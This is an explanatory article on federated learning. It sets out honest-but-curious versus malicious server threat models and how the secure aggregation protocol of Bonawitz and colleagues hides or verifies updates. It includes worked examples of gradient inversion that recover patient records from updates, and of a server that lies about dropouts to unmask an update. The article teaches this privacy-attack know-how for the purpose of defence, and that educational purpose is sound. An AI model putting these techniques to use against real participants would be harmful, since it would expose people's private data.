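# Honest-but-curious and malicious servers in federated learning, and how a server's aggregate can be verified

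## How federated learning works and who could learn what from it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many people or organisations, without their handing the data over. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method. Their paper, *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), proposed it for phones, whose owners type and photograph many things they would not want on a company's computers. Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, uses it to improve its predictions. Hospitals and banks, which often cannot pool their records for legal reasons, have also adopted it.

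Participants (the devices or organisations that hold the data) must trust the server in two respects. The server may work out a participant's records from their changes to the model. It may also combine the changes wrongly, by accident or on purpose, and send everyone a model that does not reflect their data. Cryptographers have built different protections against each risk, so a server that proves it added the changes correctly may still have worked out somebody's records.

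### One round of training

A model, for this purpose, is a long list of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks participants from those available. A phone might qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
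2. The server sends them the current model and a training program.
3. Each participant runs the program on its own data and obtains an update, a vector with one number for each parameter.
4. The server collects the updates and computes their aggregate, that is, their sum or weighted average. It may stop waiting once enough participants have reported and drop the stragglers.
5. The server applies the aggregate to the model, and the next round starts from the result.

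The update in step 3 comes in two forms, the first of which is a gradient. Each entry of a gradient gives the rate at which the model's error, called the loss, would rise if the corresponding parameter increased slightly, so moving the parameters against the gradient reduces the error. If every participant computes a single gradient over all its data and sends it, the method is called federated SGD, after stochastic gradient descent. It needs many rounds, which makes it slow on phones, where uploading an update takes longer than computing it.

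Federated averaging, the algorithm that McMahan and colleagues proposed, therefore lets each participant take many small steps before it reports. A participant with n records that works in batches of B and passes over its data E times takes E·n/B steps. With 600 records, batches of 50 and 20 passes, that makes 240 steps between one message and the next. The update is then the total change in the weights, and the server forms the new model as

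new model = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … + n_K w_K) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

where w₁ is the model that the first participant ended up with and n₁ is its number of records, and so on for all K participants. Suppose a hospital with 3,000 records raises a certain weight by 0.2 and a hospital with 1,000 records lowers it by 0.4. The average change is (3,000 × 0.2 − 1,000 × 0.4) / 4,000 = 0.05. In their experiments McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than with synchronised gradient descent.

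If each participant multiplies its update by its record count and sends the result along with the count, the server can apply the formula by dividing the total of the weighted updates by the total of the counts. Secure aggregation, a family of cryptographic protocols that give the server a sum while hiding its terms, is possible here because the server needs only these totals, not any single participant's numbers.

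How such a protocol has to work depends a lot on who participates. Avent and colleagues put the population of phones at a million to ten billion, of which the server selects 50 to 5,000 for each round. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of those selected drop out midway because someone unplugs them or the connection fails. When the participants are institutions, there are 2 to 100 of them, nearly always online, known to the server by name and present in round after round. *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) describes one such collaboration, in which 20 hospital sites built a model to estimate how much oxygen patients arriving with COVID-19 symptoms would need over the next 24 and 72 hours.

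The difference both weakens and strengthens privacy. An average of five hospitals' updates hides each one less well than an average over a thousand phones. But unlike a phone that connects to the server only once, a hospital can keep every model it has received and call the others to compare them.

### From an update back to a record

An update can never contain more information than the data that produced it, and it usually contains much less, but what remains may be the sensitive part. In a footnote to the original federated learning paper, McMahan and colleagues noted that if a model's inputs are counts of the words in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed.

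A slightly more general case is a single unit of a neural network, which computes z = w·x + b. Here x is the record (a list of numbers), w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a number called the bias. The rest of the network turns z into a prediction, which is compared with the right answer to compute the loss. Let δ be the slope of the loss with respect to z. Raising one weight by a small amount changes z by that amount times the matching entry of x, so the gradient for the weights is δx. Raising the bias changes z by the same amount, so the gradient for the bias is δ. A participant that trains on one record sends both gradients, and whoever receives them can divide the weight gradient by the bias gradient to recover x.

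For example, let the record be x = (0.2, 0.7), a patient's age and blood pressure on a scale from 0 to 1, and let δ = −3. The participant sends (−0.6, −2.1) for the weights and −3 for the bias. The server knows δ because it is the bias gradient, so it can compute −0.6 / −3 = 0.2 and −2.1 / −3 = 0.7, which recovers the record exactly. Sending the change in weights and bias after one training step instead of the gradient would not protect the record, because the step multiplies the weight and bias gradients by the same factor, which cancels in the division.

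As early as 2017, Phong, Aono and colleagues pointed out in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption* that local data may leak in this kind of system to an honest-but-curious server, meaning one that follows the protocol but inspects what it receives. *Inverting Gradients* (2020) proves a more general result for fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every input. The input to such a layer can be determined from its gradients wherever the layer sits in the network, as long as the gradients are not all zero. If only fully connected layers come before that layer, the server can work back to the original record.

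The division recovers the record when there is only one, but averaging over several records mixes them. Suppose the participant trains on two patients, the second with x = (0.9, 0.1) and a slope of −1. It now sends the averaged gradients, (−0.75, −1.1) and −2. Dividing the first by the second gives (0.375, 0.55), which matches neither patient. *Cutting Through Privacy* (Diana, Nusser and colleagues, 2025) gives the general formula. The division returns a weighted mix of all the records in the batch, with each record's weight equal to its own slope divided by the sum of the slopes. The server does not know those weights. In the example, it has three numbers but would need six, four for the two records and two for the slopes.

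A real layer has hundreds or thousands of units, and each gives the server a different mix. Many networks use ReLU units, which switch off when z is below zero, and a unit that is off for a record contributes nothing to that record's gradient. If a unit is on for only one record in the batch, the division therefore returns that record cleanly. The server can then subtract the record's contribution from every other unit's gradient, which may leave another unit with only one record, and so on. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, used this to recover 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from a single gradient, with a server that only watched an honestly trained network. Their attack requires a fully connected first layer that uses ReLU.

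For other networks, the attacker starts from a random image, computes the gradient it would produce, and keeps adjusting the image until that gradient matches the observed one. This also gets harder with larger batches. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), a study of image models that participants only partly retrain, reports an improved attack that raised the quality of reconstructed images from 12.10 to 20.97 on a standard scale (PSNR) with four images in a batch. The gains were smaller at 16 and 32 images because averaging obscured most of the signal.

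Federated averaging also makes reconstruction harder, because the server sees only the model before and after local training. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) proved in *SoK* that reconstruction becomes much more difficult as the number of local steps grows. They also found that the attacks worked only early in training, and that simple measures such as rounding the gradients coarsely defeated them. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, judged image reconstruction by gradient matching improbable in modern, performance-optimised systems, even with a single image in the batch.

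These findings are compatible because the two studies tested different conditions. Valadi and colleagues tested gradient matching on image classifiers and object detectors, but left out the division method and attackers with a model of what the data should look like. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi attacked networks in which the server gets the equations directly from the first layer, and they assumed one gradient per round instead of hundreds of local steps. A phone that trains a large image model for many steps is probably fairly well protected against an honest-but-curious server, but a hospital that sends single gradients from a small network trained on a table of patient values is not. Hospitals and banks mostly have data in tables of that kind.

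Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. Sweden's privacy authority concluded that the weights they exchanged might contain sensitive information that an attack could expose, and the project was not extended. The authority did not require a successful attack to reach that conclusion. Valadi and colleagues' own results do not settle whether the weights were vulnerable, because the pilot used tabular data. Swedish regulators have since become more open to federated learning, provided that someone assesses the specific risks.

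### Who sees what

The server is the obvious suspect, because the updates arrive there, but it is not the only party with something to look at.

| Party | Sees during training | Sees afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | Its own data and update; the model that the server sends in each round it joins | The finished model, if the server distributes it |
| Server | Every version of the model; who takes part; every single update, or only their sum under secure aggregation | The finished model and anything it kept |
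| End user (anyone who can query or inspect the finished model without having taken part) | Nothing | The model's answers, or its parameters if the model runs on the user's own device |
| Outsider | Encrypted traffic, so who connects and when; the contents only if the encryption fails or someone leaks them | Whatever the public can see of the model |

A participant that joins two rounds in a row can also obtain the aggregate of everyone's updates by subtracting the first model from the second. Avent and colleagues point out that a finished model may go to hundreds of millions of phones, and that someone who fully controls one of those phones can read the model's parameters, while an ordinary user gets only predictions. They also note that the engineers who run the training may see a whole series of models from different runs.

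A party can also have more than one role. A phone's owner can be a participant and later an end user, and a server can enrol phones of its own. How much a party learns also depends on whether it follows the protocol, as an honest-but-curious party does, or departs from it in any way, as a malicious party may.

*Privacy Attacks in Federated Learning*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates the resulting risks by whether the attacker works on the updates or on the result. Input privacy means that no party learns more about a participant's update than the intended output reveals. Output privacy means that the aggregate or the finished model does not itself reveal individual training records. NIST's examples of output privacy failures include training images that researchers extracted from a finished image classifier and text extracted from the language model GPT-2.

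Input privacy prevents parties from learning more than the intended output reveals, but that output can itself expose a party's data. Suppose two banks train a model together using a protocol that discloses only the sum of their updates. Each bank can subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's. Input privacy is still intact, because the protocol was supposed to disclose the sum. Secure aggregation protects input privacy, so it cannot prevent this. The usual way to protect output privacy is differential privacy, which adds noise to limit how far one person's data can change the result. A system could have both kinds of privacy and still return a wrong sum, because neither covers whether the server computed it correctly.

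### The cryptographic tools

Protocols that hide updates or check sums use a handful of standard tools, and five of them come up constantly.

In modular arithmetic, counting starts again from zero when it reaches a chosen number, called the modulus. With a modulus of 100, 73 + 45 = 18. If someone adds a uniformly random number from 0 to 99 to 73, every result from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so no one can learn anything about the 73 from the result. Updates consist of fractions, so participants first scale and round them to whole numbers, and they choose a modulus large enough that the true sum cannot wrap around.

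Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing about it until enough of them are combined. To share the number 7 modulo 10 among three people, one can give them 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 17, or 7 modulo 10. Any two of the pieces are equally consistent with every possible secret. If people hold shares of several secrets, each person can add their own shares to get a share of the total. NIST's *Protecting Model Updates in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* explains that this is enough to build a simple form of secure aggregation.

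A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a string of numbers as long as needed, and nobody without the seed can feasibly tell the string from true randomness. The same seed always gives the same string, so two phones that share a seed can each produce the same million numbers without sending them.

A digital signature lets anyone check who issued a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the message is true. The signer uses a private key, everyone else checks with the matching public key, and forging a signature without the private key is infeasible.

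A commitment works like a sealed envelope. The sender computes a short value from a number and fresh randomness, then publishes that value, which reveals nothing about the number. The sender later opens the commitment by disclosing the number and the randomness, and cannot feasibly find a different number that fits the published value.

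## Honest-but-curious and malicious adversaries, defined and told apart

Cryptographers prove a protocol secure only against a stated kind of attacker, usually either honest-but-curious (also called semi-honest or passive) or malicious (also called active). A malicious party may send false messages, withhold messages or stop halfway. Both definitions come from secure multi-party computation, which studies how several parties can compute a result from private inputs without revealing them to one another. Secure aggregation is the case in which the computation is a sum.

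### Security against an honest-but-curious party

*A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) defines a party's view as its private input, the random numbers it drew and every message it received. An honest-but-curious party can learn from a run only what it can compute from its view, so if the view contains no new information, no later analysis can produce any.

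"Nothing new" is hard to define exactly because the server is supposed to learn the sum and may already know a good deal about the participants from other sources. Cryptographers therefore ask whether a party could have produced its view by itself, from its own input and the output it was due to receive. They call a program that does this a simulator. If the simulator's fake views cannot be told apart from real ones, the party learned nothing from the real messages that it could not have worked out from its input and output.

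For example, suppose hospitals A, B and C have the updates 12, 30 and 25, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one hospital adds and the other subtracts. A and B share 41, A and C share 88, and B and C share 17. A sends 12 + 41 + 88 = 141, which is 41 modulo 100. B sends 30 − 41 + 17 = 6. C sends 25 − 88 − 17 = −80, which is 20 modulo 100. The server adds 41, 6 and 20 and gets 67, the correct sum, because each mask was added once and subtracted once.

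A simulator receives only the number 67. It picks two random numbers from 0 to 99, say 73 and 58, and sets the third to 36 so that the three add up to 67 modulo 100. In the real run, all 10,000 triples with that sum are equally likely, whatever the three updates were, and the simulator produces each of them with the same probability. The server therefore learns only the sum from the real messages. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, state this as a lemma for any number of participants. Their protocol, designed at Google, is the standard reference for secure aggregation in federated learning.

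The general definition repeats the comparison for all inputs and for every group of parties that might be dishonest. One record contains the group's views from a real run and everyone's outputs. The other contains views a simulator makes up from the group's inputs and outputs, and the outputs a correct computation would give. The protocol is secure if no efficient program can tell the two records apart with more than a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on as the security parameter n grows. Evans and colleagues give 128 or 256 as the usual values for n. The records include the outputs because a protocol that hid every update but returned a wrong sum would otherwise pass.

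An honest-but-curious attacker is quite weak. Lindell (2017), in *How To Simulate It*, points out that a party that picks its random numbers in a non-random way is no longer honest-but-curious, and may be able to break the protocol completely. Suppose B and C choose the masks they share with A, and both use numbers that the server knows in advance. The server can then subtract the masks and read A's update, and A cannot tell the fixed numbers from random ones.

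### Security against a malicious party

Simulating the view is not enough once a party may cheat, and Lindell gives two reasons. A malicious party need not use the input it was supposed to use, so there is no agreed input and output to give the simulator. It may also try to spoil the result for the others, and its own view would not show whether it had succeeded.

Cryptographers therefore compare the whole run with an ideal one, in which everybody relies on a trusted party that cannot be bribed or hacked. For a sum, the ideal run goes like this:

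1. The honest parties send their updates to the trusted party. The dishonest ones send whatever they like.
2. The trusted party adds up the updates and gives the result to the dishonest parties first.
3. The dishonest parties tell it to continue or to abort.
4. If they choose to continue, the trusted party gives the honest parties the result. If they abort, it tells the honest parties that the run failed.

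In the ideal run, dishonest parties can only lie about their own inputs or abort. They cannot read an honest party's update, alter the addition, or choose their own updates after seeing the others. A real protocol is secure against malicious parties if, for every efficient attack on it, some attack on the ideal run gives the attackers the same information and the honest parties the same results, up to differences that no efficient program can detect. Attackers can therefore do nothing worse in a secure real protocol than they could in the ideal run.

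No protocol can stop a participant from lying about its input. If two people want to know who earns more, either can enter an absurd salary, and the trusted party will compare the numbers it is given. A hospital can likewise send an update computed from invented patient records. Bonawitz and colleagues mention a participant that doubles its real values, which the server would find hard to detect.

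The definition is usually called security with abort because it allows the adversary to abort. Somebody has to learn the result first, and whoever does can refuse to send the last message. If fewer than a third of the parties are dishonest, protocols exist that always deliver the result to everyone. That limit rises to just under half if the parties have a broadcast channel, which guarantees that all of them receive the same message. With more dishonest parties than that, protocols generally have to allow aborts. In federated learning the server usually carries all the traffic, because phones cannot contact each other directly. A malicious server can therefore end any run by refusing to forward messages.

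An abort can also leak information. Suppose a server alters a message so that a hospital's software stops if its update is positive and continues otherwise. The server then learns whether the update is positive by watching whether the software stops. The definition from Evans and colleagues rules this out by requiring that an honest party's chance of aborting not depend on its own input.

### Privacy and correctness as separate promises

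A protocol that matches the ideal run is both private and correct, but its designers may prove only one of the two. Correctness without privacy is easy, because every participant can publish its signed update for anyone to add up. Bonawitz and colleagues prove privacy without correctness against malicious parties. Their theorem shows that honest participants' updates stay hidden except for their sum, and they write that also guaranteeing a correct result is much harder when some participants cheat. A cheating participant can, for instance, submit numbers outside the allowed range or give other participants inconsistent shares of its secrets.

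Their theorem leaves out a false announcement by the server for a simpler reason. In their protocol, the server receives the sum and uses it to build the next model, while the participants are meant to learn nothing. If the server tells the participants a false sum, this does not contradict any output of the protocol, and the privacy proof still holds. To rule it out, the designers would have to define a different ideal run, in which the trusted party also gives the participants the true sum or a way to check it.

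### Dropouts and covert cheats

A fail-stop party fits neither description, because it follows its instructions but may halt early. Phones do this so often that Bonawitz and colleagues wrote their honest-but-curious proof to cover participants that abort at any point. The simple masking in the example fails when a party drops out. If C disappears before sending its message, the server adds A's 41 and B's 6 and gets 47 instead of 12 + 30 = 42, because the masks that C shared with the others are still in the total.

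*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) describes parties that are willing to cheat but afraid of being caught, such as companies and governments that would be badly hurt by bad press. A protocol secure against covert parties has a deterrence factor ε, the minimum probability that the honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. With ε = 1/2, a cheating party may escape detection up to half the time, and may then read private inputs or bias the result.

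In their two-party protocol, one party prepares two scrambled copies of the computation. The other picks one at random to open and inspect, and they use the remaining copy. A party that tampers with one copy has a 1/2 chance of being caught, and using ten copies raises the chance to 9/10. Under the weakest of the three versions of the definition, the protocol needs only twice the computation and communication of the honest-but-curious protocol it builds on.

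Aumann and Lindell tied ε to how often a party cheats, because a party that behaves honestly 99 times out of 100 cannot be caught in more than 1% of runs. They made the guarantee hold against all attackers, including reckless ones. They had also considered limiting it to parties whose messages look honest, but that would have left out anyone willing to take a one-in-a-million risk of being caught, and such a party might then read everybody's input in every run.

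Federated learning runs for many rounds, so even a low ε can expose a server that cheats repeatedly. With ε as low as 0.01, a server that cheats in each of 500 rounds escapes detection with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. But a server that cheats once, to read one person's update, escapes 99% of the time. A low ε may therefore deter a server that skimps on every round, but it would do little against one that wants a particular record.

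Catching a cheat is also easier than proving to others that it cheated. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) identifies this difficulty as a drawback that keeps covert protocols out of many practical settings. Asharov and Orlandi proposed a variant in 2012 in which the honest party obtains a proof of cheating that any third party can check. A hospital could take such a proof to a regulator. Pankova and Laud, in *Verifiable Computation in Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority*, add a verification phase after the run, which a misbehaving party has only a negligible chance of passing undetected. The parties already have the result by then, so the check can expose a cheat but cannot undo what the cheat has learned.

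### Collusion

The definitions treat colluding parties as one attacker with a combined view. If the server in the example colludes with hospital C, it can remove C's masks from the other two messages, which leaves 53 from A and 89 from B. Both still contain the mask that A and B share, so the colluders learn only that A's and B's updates total 42, which they could already get by subtracting C's 25 from the overall total of 67. If B also colludes, they can get A's update by subtraction, just as each of two banks training together can get the other's.

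A protocol's guarantee holds only up to a certain number of dishonest parties, called the corruption threshold. Bonawitz and colleagues' protocol can keep updates hidden from a malicious server colluding with just under a third of the participants. Other designs tolerate no collusion. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add numbers it cannot read. A leader generates the keys and gives every participant the same decryption key. If a single participant passed that key on, the server could decrypt every update. The design therefore depends on every participant being honest, which the paper justifies on the grounds that they are organisations subject to privacy regulations, with little incentive to misbehave.

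Splitting the work between two servers also limits what any one party can see. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025) assumes that both servers are honest-but-curious and do not collude with each other, though either may collude with participants. A participant in this design can be both honest-but-curious and malicious, following the protocol to avoid detection while submitting poisoned updates. *PRoVeFL* (2026) allows all but one of the servers to be malicious, so they may alter or drop updates or send back a wrong model.

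A proof also has to specify when parties turn dishonest. In the static model, the attacker controls a fixed set of parties from the start. In the adaptive model, it may take over more parties during the run and choose them based on what it has already seen, which better describes a hacker. Proving security is harder in the adaptive model, and Evans and colleagues consider only static corruption, as they say most work in the field does.

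### Hard cases

Real servers can be hard to classify as honest-but-curious or malicious, even though the definitions are distinct. A server that stores every message for years is still honest-but-curious, since its view already includes everything it received. But if the protocol tells the server to delete the messages after each round, keeping them is a deviation, even though nobody outside could notice it.

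A server that lies about who dropped out is malicious. The obvious way to repair a sum after a dropout is to ask the remaining hospitals for the masks they shared with the missing one. Suppose the server has received A's message, 41, but claims that A dropped out. B and C reveal their masks, 41 and 88, and the server computes 41 − 41 − 88 = −88, which is 12 modulo 100 and A's exact update. Bonawitz and colleagues noticed that an honest-but-curious server could also obtain A's update, without breaking a rule, if A's message arrived after B and C had revealed their masks. Because the fault would then lie with the repair procedure, they added a second mask to each update.

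A server that skips work to save money is also malicious under the definition, even if it has no interest in anybody's data. It might average only 600 of 1,000 updates or send out the previous aggregate again. Zhang and Yu (2022), in *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning*, note that a server might deviate in its own interest. The definition does not depend on motive, so a software bug with the same effect would count too. Some cases are difficult to judge because many protocols allow the server to drop stragglers. The server is allowed to leave out 400 updates that came late but not 400 that came in time, and the participants cannot tell from the model they receive which it did.

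Whether a server that sends an unusual model has broken the rules depends on what the training protocol requires. Secure aggregation's guarantee holds however the participants' updates were produced, so the server can choose weights that make the updates reveal more than usual and still carry out every step of the aggregation as written. It has deviated if the training protocol requires each model to be the previous one plus the aggregate, but it may not have if the protocol requires only a model of the right shape. In the first round there is no previous model to compare with, so the server has broken a rule only if the protocol specifies how to choose the starting weights, such as at random. *No More Guessing* (2026), which presents an attack of this kind, calls such a server malicious. The paper assumes that participants use the weights they receive without checking them, but that the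 server cannot change the network's architecture.

A server that invents participants is clearly malicious, and even a correct sum can then fail to protect individual updates. If the server made up 999 of the 1,000 updates in a round, it can subtract them from the sum to get the remaining one. Bonawitz and colleagues describe a version of this in which the server impersonates all the other participants to one phone, collects the shares of that phone's secrets and recovers its update. To prevent this, they assume a public key infrastructure, a register that ties each signing key to one participant. The register does not help against a server that owns many of the registered phones. Those phones count as colluding participants, and there must be fewer of them than the threshold.

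Finally, an honest operator may lose control of its machine. If thieves copy the stored messages after the run, they get only the server's view, which is exactly what honest-but-curious security covers. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois give this kind of theft as a reason to take the honest-but-curious model seriously. If intruders control the machine during the run, they can make it do anything, and only security against malicious parties helps. The operator is honest in both cases, so the company's honesty does not determine which kind of adversary its server will be.

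### Is an honest-but-curious server a realistic assumption?

Papers that appeared within a few months of each other assume very different servers. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes a server that everyone can fully trust. *MedHE* (2025) assumes one that tries to infer patient information but cannot corrupt the aggregation. *No More Guessing* and *PRoVeFL* assume malicious servers. Zhang and Yu found that researchers who want to check the server commonly assume that it is malicious and the participants are honest-but-curious, while those who want to check the participants assume that the participants misbehave and the server is honest-but-curious. Researchers often seem to choose an adversary that suits their proposed method, rather than relying on evidence of how servers behave.

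There are still real arguments for assuming an honest-but-curious server, most commonly reputation. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) assumes that the server will not collude with participants because large organisations tend to run such servers and face much heavier regulation than individual, possibly anonymous participants. Its appendix also considers a server that pools its view with all but one of the participants, though all of them still follow the protocol.

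Cheating puts a company's reputation at risk only if somebody can discover it. A participant sees its own messages and the next model, but usually cannot tell whether the server counted its update. Aumann and Lindell discuss earlier work on "honest-looking" parties, which deviate from the protocol only where nobody can detect it. Fear of exposure is a reason to expect a company to be honest-looking or covert, but not to expect it to be honest where nobody can check.

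A company's reputation also does little to restrain the people inside it, because an administrator who takes a bribe does not bear the company's losses. Outsiders can break in too, and Evans and colleagues write that security experts have long accepted that it is nearly impossible to run a fully secure complex system. For machines that hold secret keys, they suggest splitting the work between two servers with different software, run by different parts of the organisation. Designs with two aggregation servers use the same idea, which protects well against a lone insider or a single break-in. But the two operators must still keep their promise not to pool their data, and the reason to believe they will is again their reputation or a contract.

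The legal argument is that contracts and privacy law make cheating expensive. The argument is strongest for hospitals and banks, which can write audits and penalties into their agreement. But if a court orders an operator to hand over stored messages, the authorities get what the server saw, and honest-but-curious security limits what they can learn from it. If the court orders the operator to change its software, a law-abiding company becomes a malicious party in the cryptographic sense. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would remove protections from a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after getting into the phone another way.

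Efficiency has become a weaker reason to assume an honest-but-curious server in secure aggregation. In 2007 Aumann and Lindell wrote that very few truly efficient protocols existed for malicious parties. Ten years later Bonawitz and colleagues reported that the extra steps against malicious parties only slightly increase computation and communication. However, they left those steps out of their measurements and did not count the overhead of the public key infrastructure, which somebody other than the server has to run. The steps also protect only the privacy of inputs. Efficiency is therefore a poor reason to assume an honest-but-curious server when analyzing privacy, but it may still be a good one when analyzing whether the sum is correct.

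Some reasons for using the honest-but-curious model do not depend on how servers actually behave. Lindell considers it sufficient when the parties essentially trust each other and want to be sure that no record of their input ends up elsewhere. It is also a useful first step, because designers can strengthen an honest-but-curious protocol with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a party show that it followed the rules without revealing its secrets. TU Berlin's *The Threat Model for Federated Aggregation*, a course text, makes the stronger claim that the model matches how Google and similar providers actually operate. It offers no evidence, and outsiders would find it hard to get any.

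NIST's *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, a post written with a member of the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, states that it is often very difficult to say with confidence whether attackers will be honest-but-curious, malicious or something in between. Assuming the wrong kind of attacker can leave a system without enough protection. The post interviews winners of a UK–US prize competition for privacy technology. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool said that no formal model can yet describe the different assumptions, which makes defences hard to compare. Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics said that every new system has many components that need separate testing, and that designing a new architecture is easier than attacking one thoroughly. Michael Fenton of the data company Trūata blamed many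 privacy breaches on small flaws in the overall design, typically where somebody had added privacy features to an older system. A proof about either kind of adversary would not reveal such flaws, because it covers only the protocol.

NIST advises designers to write down the most important risks of a particular deployment and to include in the threat model every ability an attacker would need to make them happen. For twenty hospitals that keep their server in one member's data centre, the list would probably include an administrator who reads the logs, a stolen backup and a break-in during training. The honest-but-curious model covers the administrator and the stolen backup, but not an intruder who changes what the server does.

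## Secure aggregation against each kind of server

In 2017 Bonawitz and colleagues published two versions of their protocol, one for an honest-but-curious server and one for a malicious server. Both hide updates in the same way, but the version for a malicious server adds signatures, a registry of keys and one more round of messages, because without them a server can read a participant's update by lying about who is still online.

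### Masks that cancel

Suppose participants 1, 2 and 3 hold the updates 5, 9 and 4, and all arithmetic is modulo 100. A real update has thousands or millions of entries, and the protocol treats each one the same way. Participants 1 and 2 share the mask 37, participants 1 and 3 share 81, and participants 2 and 3 share 20. In each pair, the participant with the lower number adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

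| Participant | Update | Calculation | Message to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 + 37 + 81 = 123 | 23 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 − 37 + 20 = −8 | 92 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 − 81 − 20 = −97 | 3 |

The messages add up to 118, which is 18 modulo 100, the same as 5 + 9 + 4.

Each mask must be as long as the update it hides. With 1,000 participants and a million parameters, each participant would need 999 masks of a million numbers each, which is far too much to send. Each pair therefore agrees only on a short seed, and both partners use a pseudorandom generator to expand it into the same mask.

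The server carries all the messages between phones, so the participants use Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on seeds without revealing them to the server. In a toy version with modulus 23 and base 5, participant 1 picks the private key 7 and publishes 5⁷, which is 17 modulo 23. Participant 2 picks 3 and publishes 5³, which is 10. Participant 1 then computes 10⁷, participant 2 computes 17³, and both get 14. The server sees only 17 and 10, and with numbers of realistic size it cannot feasibly work out the shared value from them. Each participant can use the same public key with every other participant.

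If participant 3 drops out, the server has to remove 81 and 20 from the total. Asking participants 1 and 2 for the seeds could take several rounds, because either might drop out before answering. So each participant splits its private key into shares before it sends its update, and encrypts one share for each of the others. If a participant drops out, the server collects enough shares to rebuild its key and recomputes all of that participant's masks.

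Bonawitz and colleagues use Shamir's secret sharing, which lets the designers choose how many shares are enough to recover a secret. To let any two of three people recover the secret 6, one picks a random line that equals 6 at x = 0, such as 6 + 4x modulo 11. The shares are its values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 3 and 7. Two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but one share leaves every secret possible, because some line connects it to each of them. A threshold of t shares requires a polynomial of degree t − 1 instead of a line.

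### A false report of a dropout

The protocol described so far hides the updates from a server that reports dropouts truthfully. Suppose all three messages arrive but the server claims that participant 1 dropped out. Participants 2 and 3 return their shares of participant 1's key, and the server uses them to recompute the masks 37 and 81. It subtracts the masks from participant 1's message and recovers participant 1's update, 23 − 37 − 81 = −95, which is 5 modulo 100.

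Only a malicious server carries out this attack. An honest-but-curious server holds the same three messages but never asks for the key of a participant whose message has arrived. Participants 2 and 3 cannot detect the malicious server's lie, because only the server knows which messages it has received.

To close the gap, Bonawitz and colleagues give each participant a second seed, which no partner knows, to generate a personal mask. Suppose the personal masks are 62, 15 and 48. The messages become 85, 7 and 51, which add up to 43 modulo 100. Each participant also splits its personal seed into shares and distributes them along with the shares of its key. At the end, the server may request shares of a participant's key if the participant dropped out, or shares of its personal seed if it survived, but not both.

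If no one dropped out, the server rebuilds the three personal masks, which total 25 modulo 100, and gets 43 − 25 = 18. If participant 3 dropped out before sending its message, the server has 85 + 7 = 92. It subtracts the remaining participants' personal masks, 62 and 15, and then the leftover pair masks, 81 and 20. The result is −86, or 14 modulo 100, which is the sum of participant 1's and participant 2's values.

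A server that falsely reports participant 1 as dropped now gets 85 − 37 − 81 = −33, or 67 modulo 100, which is the update 5 hidden by the personal mask 62. An honest participant never reveals both kinds of share for the same person, so the server cannot also obtain the seed for that mask. The personal mask also protects a message that arrives late.

The lie still removes participant 1's update from the sum, although participant 1 sent it in time. The later safeguards keep a false dropout report from exposing data, but they do not make the server include every update it receives in time.

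### How many participants must respond

A server can also tell different participants different things. It might tell participant 2 that participant 1 has dropped out and participant 3 that participant 1 is still there, to collect shares of both participant 1's key and personal seed. Whether this works depends on the threshold t.

The server needs t shares of the key and t shares of the seed, which makes 2t. Among n participants, each honest one gives up at most one share concerning participant 1. Each colluding one gives up both. If c participants collude, the server can therefore collect at most n + c shares, and it fails as long as 2t > n + c. This is the condition in the theorem that Bonawitz and colleagues prove for malicious servers. Against a server acting alone, more than half of the participants must respond. If the server may collude with up to ⌈n/3⌉ − 1 participants, the threshold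 must be at least ⌊2n/3⌋ + 1. (The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down and ⌈ ⌉ round up.)

For 100 participants, this gives:

| | Malicious server alone | Malicious server with up to 33 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who must respond | 51 | 67 |
| Dropouts the round can survive | 49 | 33 |
| Honest updates in the sum, at least | 51 | 34 |

With a threshold of 67, the server needs 134 shares. The 67 honest participants give it 67 and the 33 colluding ones give it 66, so it has 133, one too few. A 34th colluding participant would give it the missing share.

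The condition is looser for an honest-but-curious server, because it never asks for both kinds of share for the same participant. The guarantee holds as long as fewer than t participants collude with the server. At a threshold of 51, the protocol reveals only the sum of the remaining updates to an honest-but-curious server with 50 colluding participants, but it tolerates only one colluding participant if the server is malicious.

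### The signed list of survivors

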